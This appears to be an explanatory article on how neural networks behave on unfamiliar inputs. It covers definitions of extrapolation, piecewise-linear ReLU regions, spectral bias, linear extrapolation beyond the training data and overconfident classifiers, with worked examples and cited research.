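# Gaps and jumps in training data, and how neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs

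## What do "unfamiliar input" and "discontinuity" mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer fits to examples. A well-fitted network usually gives a good answer when an input resembles those examples, and its answer changes gradually as the input changes. On inputs unlike the examples, it may give a wrong answer with high confidence, or very different answers to two nearly identical inputs. Researchers call such inputs unfamiliar, out of distribution or beyond the data, and they call the behaviour brittle, erratic or discontinuous. They do not all mean the same things by these words, so some long-running disagreements about neural networks are partly disagreements about definitions.

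### A function fitted to examples

The input to a network is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, or a single point in a space of 784 dimensions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its numbers by weights, adds constants, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and its input. The network's final output may be one number, such as a temperature, or a score for each possible label.

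Training sets the network's parameters, which are its weights and constants. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Only the training examples enter this calculation, but the finished network produces an output for any input of the right size. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs returns scores for any list of 784 numbers, including pure static, even though gradient descent adjusted its parameters only to lower the loss on the photographs.

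### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A network's training examples come from its training distribution, which sets how often each kind of example appears. The support of this distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. An out-of-distribution input is one the distribution would produce rarely or never.

More data of the same kind will eventually include rare inputs, but not inputs outside the support. The 2026 paper *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* treats the support as the only region from which the learner can receive correct answers, and proves that learning can fail outside it even when the support is infinite. This happens when two candidate functions agree at every point of the support but differ elsewhere, so no number of training examples can distinguish them.

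Inputs from outside the training data are fairly easy to find for a network trained on a small curated collection, but hard to find for a model trained on much of the internet. A well-known example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. It did remarkably well on sketches, paintings and clip art, which earlier networks trained on photographs had handled badly, and many took this as a sign that it could cope with unseen kinds of image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined a web-scraped collection of about 200 million images, of the sort used to train such models, and found that at least 7.9% of them, some 16 million, were sketches, paintings and the like. The comparable lower bound for ImageNet, the curated collection used to train the earlier networks, was 0.4%. CLIP did noticeably worse on the drawings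 when it was trained on natural images alone. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test pictures from the training data, but this left millions of other drawings in place.

Blurred and noisy photographs were once a standard test of unfamiliar input, but they too are now ordinary training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore built six deliberately bizarre distortions, one of which rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller unrelated pictures. To argue that these were less familiar, they searched the web collection for similar images, computed a statistical distance between sets of image features (about 70 for the new distortions and about 40 for the old ones), and compared how badly existing models did. If poor performance in that last comparison is used as evidence that inputs are unfamiliar, it would be circular to conclude from it that models do poorly on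 unfamiliar inputs.

Language models add two complications. First, developers train them in stages, initially on a huge body of text and later on instructions and human preferences, so an input may be familiar from one stage but not another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, using the example of a coding request in an unusual format. The model may have seen plenty of such code in the first stage but no similar request in the second, so it has the knowledge and still fails to follow the instruction. Second, developers seldom publish the text they used, so outsiders have to guess what it contained. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on obscure facts, uses a public body of text as a stand-in and describes its findings about exposure only as associations.

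One way around the problem is to train a small model on fully known data. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a letter-by-letter language model from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then tested it on stories with misspelled words. Typos are about as clearly out of distribution as anything can be for that model, but they are in distribution for a commercial chatbot because the web is full of them.

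### Two definitions of extrapolation

Extrapolation means prediction beyond the data, and it has two common definitions. Under the first, a network extrapolates when the input lies outside the support of the training distribution. Under the second, it does so when the input lies outside the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) describe both definitions in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* and note that they are not fully compatible.

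These definitions can conflict. If the training points form a ring, the centre of the ring is inside the hull but outside the support. The reverse can also happen. If a network trains on the heights of a thousand people and the next person is taller than all of them, that height is outside the hull but well within the range that the same population can produce.

In high dimensions this second kind of disagreement is the normal case. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the N earlier ones unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. That threshold is about 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions. At 784 dimensions, the size of the small greyscale picture above, it is more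 than 10^100, while MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has tens of thousands of pictures. Intuitively, a point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction, and a space with many dimensions has many directions in which this can happen.

Real pictures do not fill a ball evenly, so the researchers also tested collections of real pictures. They took the 512 features that a trained image network computes from each picture, picked some of those features at random, and checked how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 10 features, between 90% and 95% did, depending on the collection. With 30 features, between 0% and 14% did. They concluded that working image classifiers extrapolate nearly all the time.

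This casts doubt on the common saying that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. If almost every correct answer on a test set is an extrapolation, being outside the hull can hardly be why a network fails.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull had been computed in the wrong space. For example, if inputs vary along a line and two artificial neurons respond to position on it with overlapping bell-shaped curves, plotting one neuron's activity against the other's turns the line into an arc. A point halfway along the arc is between its neighbours on the original line, but it lies off the straight chord that joins them, and so outside their hull. To undo this bending, he trained a second network to compress the 128 activities in a classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct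 the activities from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space all or almost all of the test pictures lay inside the hull.

Balestriero and his colleagues had already shown that compression can make points appear to lie inside a hull when they don't. They took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and flattened them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the flattened pictures, many corners wrongly appeared to be surrounded. Bonnasse-Gahot's version is less vulnerable to this problem because he checked that the compressed numbers still supported the same classifications. But his result depends on how far one compresses. With sixteen numbers instead of eight, only about half of the test pictures were inside the hull.

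His other finding seems more useful to me because it does not depend on who is right about the hull. Using the sixteen-number version, he tested what predicted whether the classifier would get a picture right. Distance to the nearest training picture mattered most, and hull membership was an unreliable guide. He tested small networks on two simple collections of pictures, so the result may not always carry over. Still, it suggests a better version of the old saying: accuracy declines with distance from the training data, in any direction.

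How far an input is from the training data depends on how the input is written down. Freeborn recounts an experiment by Gary Marcus in which a network learned to copy its input from a handful of even numbers, worked on other even numbers, and gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between the even numbers 6 and 8. But in binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so a network that received binary digits was never trained on a number ending in 1.

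The network itself may even determine the relevant distance. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares inputs by how the network's output for each would respond to small changes in the parameters. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits did better on printed digits that were more similar to its training data by this measure.

### Four things called discontinuity

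The density of water gives a simple example. Below 0 °C the correct answer is about 917 kilograms per cubic metre, for ice, and above it about 1,000, for liquid. Imagine a network that learns to predict density from temperature. At least four different things about it might earn the name of discontinuity:

- A gap in the inputs. The laboratory took readings below 40 °C and above 60 °C and none in between. The density itself does nothing unusual there.
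- A jump in the correct output. At 0 °C the density changes abruptly, however many readings the laboratory takes around that point.
- Inputs that are discrete by nature. If the network also receives the name of the substance, there is nothing halfway between "water" and "mercury". Text is of this kind, since a language model receives it as tokens from a fixed list.
- An abrupt change in the trained model's output. The network might drop its prediction by 30 between 50.0 °C and 50.1 °C, where no such drop exists in nature.

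The last item describes the model, and the others describe the data or the task. A network's output can change smoothly across a gap in the data, so a break in the data need not produce a break in the model. The output can also change abruptly where the data are plentiful and the correct answer changes smoothly.

Strictly speaking, an ordinary network's output cannot jump, because the network is a continuous function. A function is continuous if you can make the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough. Multiplying by weights and adding constants are continuous operations, and so is applying the ReLU, which has a corner at zero but no jump. Feeding one continuous function into another gives a continuous function, so the network is continuous at any depth. The function a ReLU network computes consists of straight pieces joined at their edges.

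To imitate a jump, such a network has to use a steep slope. Two ReLUs are enough for the water example. Writing x for the temperature, the function

917 + 830 × [max(0, x + 0.05) − max(0, x − 0.05)]

equals 917 up to −0.05 °C, equals 1,000 from 0.05 °C upwards, and climbs between them at 830 per degree. On a graph that covers a hundred degrees it looks like a break.

Many systems turn continuous scores into a single choice, and that choice can change abruptly. If a picture scores 0.501 for "cat" and 0.499 for "dog", the system labels it "cat", but a tiny change in the picture can switch the label to "dog". Some networks also contain hard switches, such as those that send each input to only one of several sub-networks, and their outputs can jump even before any final choice.

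### Steepness, proportion and bounds

The abrupt changes are mostly steep slopes, so their steepness matters. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. For the two-ReLU function above, it is 830. The true density of water has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it changes by 83 across any interval around zero degrees, however small.

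A response is linear if the output changes in proportion to the input. For example, if moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3, then moving it by 0.2 moves the output by 0.6. A response is robust if the output change stays within a stated bound when the input changes by up to a stated amount. For example, the output might be required to change by no more than 0.5 when the input moves by up to 0.1. Any function with a Lipschitz constant of 5 meets this example requirement.

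Linearity and robustness don't imply each other, though people often confuse them. The two-ReLU function is exactly linear between −0.05 °C and 0.05 °C, but its output changes by 83 over that tenth of a degree, so it isn't robust there. A function whose output varies irregularly between 0.00 and 0.01 is very robust but not at all linear.

From here on, a "highly nonlinear failure" means one in which the error does not grow in proportion to the distance from the data. The error may stay near zero over a long distance and then rise sharply, or rise sharply at once and then level off. Lipschitz constants limit how large it can get. Suppose the network's error at some training point is e, the network has Lipschitz constant K, and the correct function has Lipschitz constant L. At a distance r from that point, the network's output has changed by at most Kr and the correct answer by at most Lr,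 so the error is at most e + (K + L)r. With e = 0.1, K = 5, L = 2 and r = 3, the limit is 21.1. If the correct answer jumps, L is infinite and the formula gives no finite limit.

This upper limit on the error is usually far too high to be informative. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, discuss the usual version for whole distributions, in which the error on new data is at most the error on familiar data plus a term for the distance between the two distributions. If the training inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the test inputs fill one with sides longer by δ, that distance is roughly δ times the square root of the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and sides a tenth longer, the distance is about 10. Adding training data does not reduce this term, so the bound cannot show that the error outside the training range will shrink. In their experiments,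 however, networks that predicted the weight of an aircraft wing, or the motion of a fluid, kept improving outside that range as the number of examples grew, although more slowly than inside it. They prove that this can happen for a class of very smooth functions, particularly those that depend only weakly on most of their inputs.

Small changes in the input can cause disproportionate failures, not only a sudden collapse far from the training data. Suresh and his co-authors also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice examination for language models. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model released in 2024, answered 82.10% correctly with clean text, 74.85% with typos in 5% of the words, and 68.78% with typos in 75% of them. Accuracy fell about 7 percentage points with the first 5% of words misspelled, but only about 6 more as that share rose to 75%. If it had kept falling at the initial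 rate, it would have reached zero well before 75%. The share of misspelled words is a crude measure of distance from the data, because a single typo in the word that decides a question may matter more than a dozen elsewhere.

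## Why does a network behave smoothly on familiar inputs?

Training controls a network's output only at the training examples. A network could match every example and its output could still swing wildly between them. This rarely happens on familiar inputs, partly because of the kind of function a ReLU network computes and partly because of the order in which gradient descent learns things.

### One linear formula per region

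A tiny network with a single input x and the output max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) has a graph with three straight pieces, which meet at the breakpoints 0 and 1. Below 0, both ReLUs output zero, so the network outputs 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, and the output is x. Above 1, both are active, and the output is 2x − 1.

With several inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. These boundaries cut the input space into linear regions, and within each region the same units are active everywhere. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so the network stays linear until the input crosses a boundary. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for a region, which is found by setting the columns that belong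 to inactive units to zero in each weight matrix and then multiplying the matrices together. This leaves a single matrix, plus a constant, however many layers the network has.

Later layers add more boundaries. The input to a second-layer unit already has bends in it, so the unit can switch once on each straight piece. Along a straight line through the input space, a layer of n units cuts each existing piece into at most n + 1 pieces. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that the total number of pieces along the line is at most the result of multiplying n + 1 across the layers. For three layers of 32 units, the limit is 33 × 33 × 33 = 35,937.

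Real networks have far fewer regions than the limit allows. Qi and colleagues counted every region of such a network inside a square of a two-dimensional input space. With random starting weights, the whole square contained about 1,150 regions, well below the limit for a single line. They then trained the network on points with random labels, which call for a very jagged function. The count rose to about 4,200 with 500 points. With 10,000 points, it fell to about 41, and the network failed to separate the labels, so training produced a simpler function when the task was too intricate. These networks were small and had only two or three inputs, so the same may not hold for large ones.

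The output bends even less than these counts suggest. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis of trained networks in which many neighbouring regions had nearly the same formula.

### The error between breakpoints

Straight pieces cannot follow a curve exactly. Suppose the correct answer is x², and the network's output is the straight line that meets this curve at a and b, a distance h apart. That line is (a + b)x − ab, so the error is (a + b)x − ab − x², or (x − a)(b − x). It is largest halfway between a and b, where it equals (h/2)², or h²/4. The second derivative f'' measures how sharply a curve bends. For x² it is 2, so the largest error can also be written as f''h²/8. For any other smooth curve that the line meets at a and b, the error is at most this expression with the largest absolute value of f'' between those points.

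The line through the two endpoints never falls below the curve x² between them, so lowering the line by half the largest gap makes the largest errors above and below the curve equal. This reduces the maximum error to f''h²/16, the smallest possible for any straight line.

On the range from −3 to 3, with pieces of width 0.5, the line through each piece's endpoints differs from x² by at most 0.0625, and the best line by at most about 0.031. Since x² reaches 9 at the ends of that range, both approximations would be hard to distinguish from the true curve on a graph. Halving the width of the pieces divides both errors by four.

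Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how close training comes to these values. They trained 24 networks on x², with eight widths and three random starts for each. Each network's maximum error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times that of the best map with the same number of pieces, and 23 of the 24 errors exceeded f''h²/8. Another network, with 12 hidden units, learned to trace a circle of radius 1. It drew a polygon with 12 corners whose radius was wrong by up to 0.08, whereas a regular 12-sided polygon with its corners on the circle is wrong by at most 0.034.

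More data helps a network place its pieces better. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 12 hidden units on x², using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. Each hidden unit could add at most one breakpoint, and the researchers counted a breakpoint as usable if the slope changed there by more than 0.05. The networks had 10, 10, 11 and 12 usable breakpoints, respectively, while the error fell from 0.399 with 5 points to 0.052 with 150. The two extra breakpoints explain little of this improvement, most of which came from better placement of the pieces. Going from 11 equal pieces to 13 lowers the best possible error by a factor of (13/11)², or about 1.4, but the actual error fell by a factor of almost 8.

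### Why more inputs need many more pieces

To keep the error below ε, each piece can be only about √ε wide in every direction in which the correct answer curves. Ignoring constants, covering a d-dimensional space then takes ε^(−d/2) pieces. An error of 0.01 requires 10 pieces with one input, 1,000 with three, and 10^784 for a greyscale picture with 784 pixels. No network has that many pieces, and no training set could determine where they should go.

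Networks can still handle pictures because real pictures occupy only a small part of the space. Bonnasse-Gahot, for example, compressed a digit classifier's internal activity to four numbers without losing accuracy. With four dimensions, the same calculation gives 10,000 pieces.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, prove a limit on error that depends on the number of regions the data occupy and the dimension of the surface the data lie on, rather than on the number of inputs. The limit applies only to new noisy measurements at the same inputs, not to new inputs. They also trained a network with 51,712 parameters on 2,048 points from a four-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space, and found that the data occupied far fewer regions than the network had parameters. This comparison slightly overstates the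 result, because 2,048 points can occupy at most 2,048 regions.

### Why gradient descent favours smooth fits

A network with spare units could still put a spike between two training points. Gradient descent tends not to produce such spikes, because it learns gradual patterns before rapid ones.

A function can be written as a sum of waves, from low-frequency waves that vary slowly across the input range to high-frequency waves that vary quickly. Rahaman and colleagues built a target from ten waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles, and trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. When they made random changes to a trained network's weights, the changes disrupted the fast waves most. They named this tendency toward low frequencies spectral bias.

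The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer, when training changes only the output weights. The gradient for each weight is the sum, over all the examples, of the network's current error times the output of the hidden unit that the weight connects to. If the error is a wave that varies slowly across the inputs, it keeps the same sign over a long stretch of examples, so their contributions add up and the weight moves quickly. A faster wave changes sign more often, so positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

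*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) works this out exactly for an idealised network with a ReLU at every possible breakpoint. Each training step multiplies the error in a given wave by 1 − 2ελ, where ε is now the step size and λ depends on the wave. Its equations imply that λ shrinks roughly as the fourth power of the frequency, so doubling the frequency makes λ about 16 times smaller. If each step halves the error in a slow wave, 0.1% of that error remains after ten steps. For a wave with twice the frequency, each step removes only about 3% of the error, so 73% remains. The gradient comes from the errors on the training examples, so once slow waves fit those examples, it vanishes and the fast waves never develop.

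For deep networks, Rahaman and colleagues offer a less exact argument. The strength of a network's fast waves depends on its Lipschitz constant, which depends on the size of its weights. Gradient descent increases the weights only gradually, so the network learns steep functions late. In their experiments, the weights did grow as the network fitted faster waves.

Spectral bias helps when the true function is smooth and the noise varies rapidly. In another experiment, the same researchers added a rapid wave to the correct labels of handwritten digits. The network's error on new digits first fell as it learned the true labels, then rose as it learned the added wave. The bias is a drawback when the true function has fine detail, and *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes it as an obstacle in scientific and engineering problems.

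It is less clear how much of the bias comes from the network rather than from the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that networks first learn the main patterns in a dataset, whatever their frequency. Its theory predicts that, with suitably constructed input features, a network will learn a chosen middle frequency before the low ones. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that the patterns common in nature happen to be low-frequency.

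The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns a rapidly changing label. Suppose the training points lie along a flower-shaped curve, and the label alternates between the tips of the petals and the notches between them. The label changes rapidly along the curve, but in the plane it depends only on the distance from the centre, which is easy to learn. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated shape.

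Transformers, the networks behind language models, seem to have a related tendency to produce outputs that don't depend on any single symbol. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights, given long enough inputs, almost surely has some inputs for which changing any one symbol leaves the output the same. The theory predicts that transformers cannot learn a function whose answer always depends on the first symbol. But in the paper's experiments they learned it at practical input lengths, so training can overcome this tendency.

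### Sensitivity near the training data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured the smoothness of trained networks in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They took a network that classified all of its training digits correctly and moved the input along closed loops, some passing through three training pictures and others through random parts of the input space. At each point, they measured how strongly the class probabilities responded to a small change in the picture, and how often the input crossed into a new linear region.

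Both measures dropped sharply near the training pictures and stayed about the same along the random loops. The network was less stable between pictures of different digits than between pictures of the same digit. In a two-dimensional slice through the input space, region boundaries had moved away from the training points during training.

A network can be wrong even when its class probabilities respond only weakly to changes in the input. Some of the misclassified pictures had responses many orders of magnitude weaker than those of correctly classified pictures. One reason is that the probabilities barely move when a network is very confident, whether or not it is correct. The drop in boundary crossings does not depend on confidence, so it is better evidence that the function is simpler near the data.

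Where a network needs its bends depends on the task. Rocha and colleagues describe networks as packing their pieces densely inside the training range, but the curve x² bends everywhere, so a network needs breakpoints everywhere to fit it. In digit classification, the correct answer is constant around each training picture and changes only between classes, so bends are more useful between classes. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) describes a late stage of training in which the number of regions near the data falls suddenly and the function becomes almost a set of flat steps. Such a function is very stable near its training examples but can be steep between them.

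Novak and colleagues also compared thousands of networks that fitted their training pictures almost perfectly. Networks whose outputs changed less, on average, in response to small input changes tended to lose less accuracy on new pictures. Training on random labels made networks more sensitive. The number of boundary crossings was a poor guide when comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units that can switch. All of these were simple, fully connected networks that classified images. Novak and colleagues warn against assuming the same pattern in tasks such as weather forecasting, where the correct answer may be sensitive to small changes in the input.

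### Are trained networks almost linear?

Some writers on AI research forums go further and argue that trained networks are almost linear. This can mean that the output changes linearly with the input, that the network stores concepts linearly, or that learning resembles linear regression, which fits a single linear formula to data. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

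Beren Millidge's post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* suggests that networks store concepts in a nearly linear way. For instance, an image generator may have an internal direction for "wearing sunglasses", and moving along it adds sunglasses to a face. People have also merged separately trained image models by averaging their weights, and have removed concepts from models by erasing a few directions. Millidge calls this evidence circumstantial, and describes his estimate that networks are about 90% linear in this sense as "completely uncalibrated". His explanations are conjectures, such as that linear functions are easier to learn by gradient descent. He also raises the possibility that networks only look linear because human brains cannot perceive nonlinear features.

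Commenters pointed to research that found nonlinear parts in stored concepts. One proposed testing for linearity directly by feeding a network the sum of two inputs and checking whether the output was the sum of the two separate outputs. Millidge replied that the relation between input and output is clearly nonlinear, and that he meant only the internal features. His evidence therefore has little bearing on how smoothly the output responds to the input.

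Dmitry Vaintrob's post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression* is about learning, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. The network breaks its input into features that each vary in only a few dimensions, and processes them separately or in small groups. The data must therefore have structure that allows this. Vaintrob considers the assumption essential, because random points in a high-dimensional space are all far apart, so no example has close neighbours. He says that engineers almost universally believe some version of it, and Millidge's examples give it some support.
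2. Within each feature, the data are roughly smooth, so that the examples near any point lie close to a flat sheet. This needs enough examples in each neighbourhood, with no large gaps. Vaintrob offers it as a belief, without measurements.
3. The correct answer is locally close to linear, or the boundary between two classes is locally flat. The error formula f''h²/8 shows when this is reasonable: the answer must bend little over the width of a neighbourhood. It fails wherever the correct answer jumps.
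4. Many weight updates affect only a small group of similar examples, such as the one that teaches a language model to complete "Barack" with "Obama". The data must contain such groups. Vaintrob bases this on a simplified model of ReLU learning and expects broader updates to occur as well.

If all four hold, learning about each group is linear regression on points that lie on a nearly flat sheet.

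The fourth assumption depends on what "similar" means. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* gives a formula for training in very small steps. In this formula, each training example changes the output at a new input in proportion to both the network's current error on that example and how closely the two inputs' gradients align. Inputs that are far apart can have closely aligned gradients, so an update that affects only inputs with similar gradients may still change the network's answers to inputs that look quite different.

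Vaintrob is more confident in the four assumptions than in the conclusion he draws from them, which he calls a "hot take". The main evidence for that conclusion is that linear regression reproduces some odd behaviour of real networks, at least fairly shallow ones. One example is double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Other explanations could produce the same curves. The model predicts that a collection of linear regressions at different scales should describe a network better than a single one, but Vaintrob reports no test of this. A commenter added that a single linear regression cannot describe even a simple mixture of several bell-shaped clusters of data.

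## What does a network compute beyond the edge of its data?

Suppose a ReLU network has learned x² between −3 and 3, using straight pieces of width 0.5 that meet the curve at their ends. Its last piece runs from 2.5 to 3 along the line 5.5x − 7.5. If no unit switches on or off beyond 3, the network follows this line for all larger x. It gives 25.5 at x = 6 and 47.5 at x = 10, where the correct answers are 36 and 100.

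The formula for the error between two breakpoints, (x − a)(b − x), also holds outside them. With a = 2.5 and b = 3, the error is at most 0.0625 between the breakpoints, but its size is 0.5 at x = 3.5, 10.5 at x = 6 and 52.5 at x = 10. The network computes the same line on both sides of x = 3, and that line is close to the curve only over a short distance.

### Why the outermost pieces never end

With one input and a finite number of breakpoints, the linear piece beyond the last breakpoint has no end. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) extends this to any number of inputs by proving that every ray from the origin eventually stays in one linear region. Flat boundaries enclose each region, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Because a ray is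 straight, it cannot return to a region after leaving it. The network has a finite number of regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one, where a single linear formula gives the output.

This argument does not establish the location of the last boundary, which may be well beyond the data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* gives a small example in which a network with six hidden units learns the line 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. When all six breakpoints started at 1, every unit was trained. When one started at 2, just past the last example, its unit output zero for every training input, so gradient descent never changed it. Beyond x = 2, that unit switched on and added its untrained slope to the output. The error on new inputs stayed higher than in the first case.

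### Straight lines along every ray

In practice, the output usually straightens out soon after the data end. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, for an idealised network with two layers of weights and one layer of ReLUs between them, trained on squared error. The proof also assumes infinitely many hidden units, random starting weights on a particular scale, and infinitely small training steps. Researchers call these last three conditions the neural tangent kernel regime. Under them, each weight barely moves, and training is equivalent to fitting a weighted sum of fixed features. Training selects the sum that matches the examples with the smallest total of squared feature weights.

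Their first theorem concerns the network's slope along a ray. Choose a direction v of length 1, go a distance t from the origin, and measure the average slope over the next stretch of length h:

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the slope and this constant is O(1/t), meaning it is at most some fixed number divided by t.

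The proof depends on how many hidden units have yet to switch on or off, because only these can still bend the output further along the ray. At distance t from the origin in direction v, a unit with weights w and constant b receives the input t(w·v) + b. Far from the origin the first term dominates, so the sign of w·v decides whether the unit ends up on or off. The unit can still be in the opposite state only if w·v is so close to zero that b outweighs t(w·v). If the weights and constants come from the same bell curve, the fraction of such units is arctan(1/t)/π, which is about 3.2% at a distance of 10 and 0.32% at a distance of 100.

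The theorem uses distance from the origin, which can be very different from distance from the edge of the data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studies the reverse case, in which the new input is at the origin and all the training data are extremely far from it. In that case, the extrapolation is quadratic instead of linear.

Real networks also break the idealised conditions. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the last hidden layer of very wide but finite ReLU networks moved significantly from its starting state, so the infinite-width theory may not fully describe their training. Experiments by Xu and colleagues give better evidence about ordinary networks. The team trained networks of two or four layers, with 64 to 512 units per layer, on quadratic functions, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values, covering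 more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, started at the edge of the training data, and recorded 100 predictions over a distance ten times the training range.

They then fitted a straight line to each set of predictions and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line explains. An R² of 1 means that the predictions lie exactly on a line. The paper's main text gives R² as always above 0.99, but its appendix more carefully gives it as above 0.99 in over 96% of cases. A score of 0.99 still allows a slight bend, though not a full parabola, because x² itself scores about 0.96 over a stretch of that length.

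A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the target function is also nearly straight along each ray. In the same experiments, networks failed outside the training range on quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which has corners but is straight along every ray from the origin. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on |x|, over a range that includes the corner at zero, extrapolates with almost no error, but they add that the training data must include every corner of the target. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but training on three teeth gives no information about where the other forty-seven are.

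### When the straight line is the right one

The second theorem of Xu and colleagues covers the case where the correct answer is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs. It assumes that the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, as a solid cube around the origin does. Under the same idealised conditions, the network's output then converges to the correct answer at every input, however far away, as the number of examples grows.

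For d inputs, as few as 2d examples can be enough, if they are d points in perpendicular directions and the d points opposite them. To check this, the researchers directly calculated the output of an infinitely wide network for 100 such training sets, and the error was zero up to rounding.

Ordinary linear regression could recover the same weighted sum from d examples. The ReLU network also needs the opposite points because different units are active on opposite sides of the origin. Take a network with one input and no constants, and train it on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 2. Units with negative weights output zero at x = 1, so the example does not train them. Only these units are active when x is negative. The network therefore learns 2x for positive inputs, but if its output for negative inputs started at zero, it stays at zero. Adding a second example, with input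 −1 and correct answer −2, lets the network learn 2x for negative inputs too.

The same failure appeared in ordinary networks with up to 32 inputs. The researchers trained them on linear targets with inputs between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10, and tested them on inputs as far out as 50. The errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when the first input was always 0.1 during training, or when some of the inputs were always positive or always negative.

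If an input never varies in the training data, no method can learn its effect. If it varies but is always positive, linear regression would still recover the exact formula, so the error comes from the network. The flexibility that lets a ReLU network fit curves also lets it have unrelated slopes on the two sides of the origin.

Xu and colleagues suggest that directions missing from the training data may explain some failures on images. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, some combinations of features never occur, so the theorem's condition does not hold.

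### Confidence can approach 100%

A classifier's scores are linear in the outermost regions too, so it can become more confident as inputs move farther from its training data. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, the class with the higher score gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the difference between the scores. If g starts at zero and grows by 0.5 for every unit of distance, the probability is 62.2% at distance 1, 92.4% at distance 5, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

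Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray. They assume only that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, and identical slopes hardly ever occur in a normally trained network. In the last region the ray enters, one class's score nearly always rises faster than the others, or falls more slowly. Its lead grows without limit, whether or not the input resembles that class. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only makes this happen farther out. In the example above, dividing by 2 moves the point where confidence reaches 99.3% from distance 10 to distance 20.

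To test the theorem, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. Every image eventually reached that level. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs of objects.

Most such pictures are impossible because pixel values have a fixed range, here 0 to 1. The theorem requires inputs that can be scaled up without limit, so it does not apply directly to images. When the researchers cut the enlarged values back to the allowed range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the pictures. But some of these pictures were almost blank, because about 96% of the values in a noise picture sit at the maximum after being multiplied by 28 and cut back.

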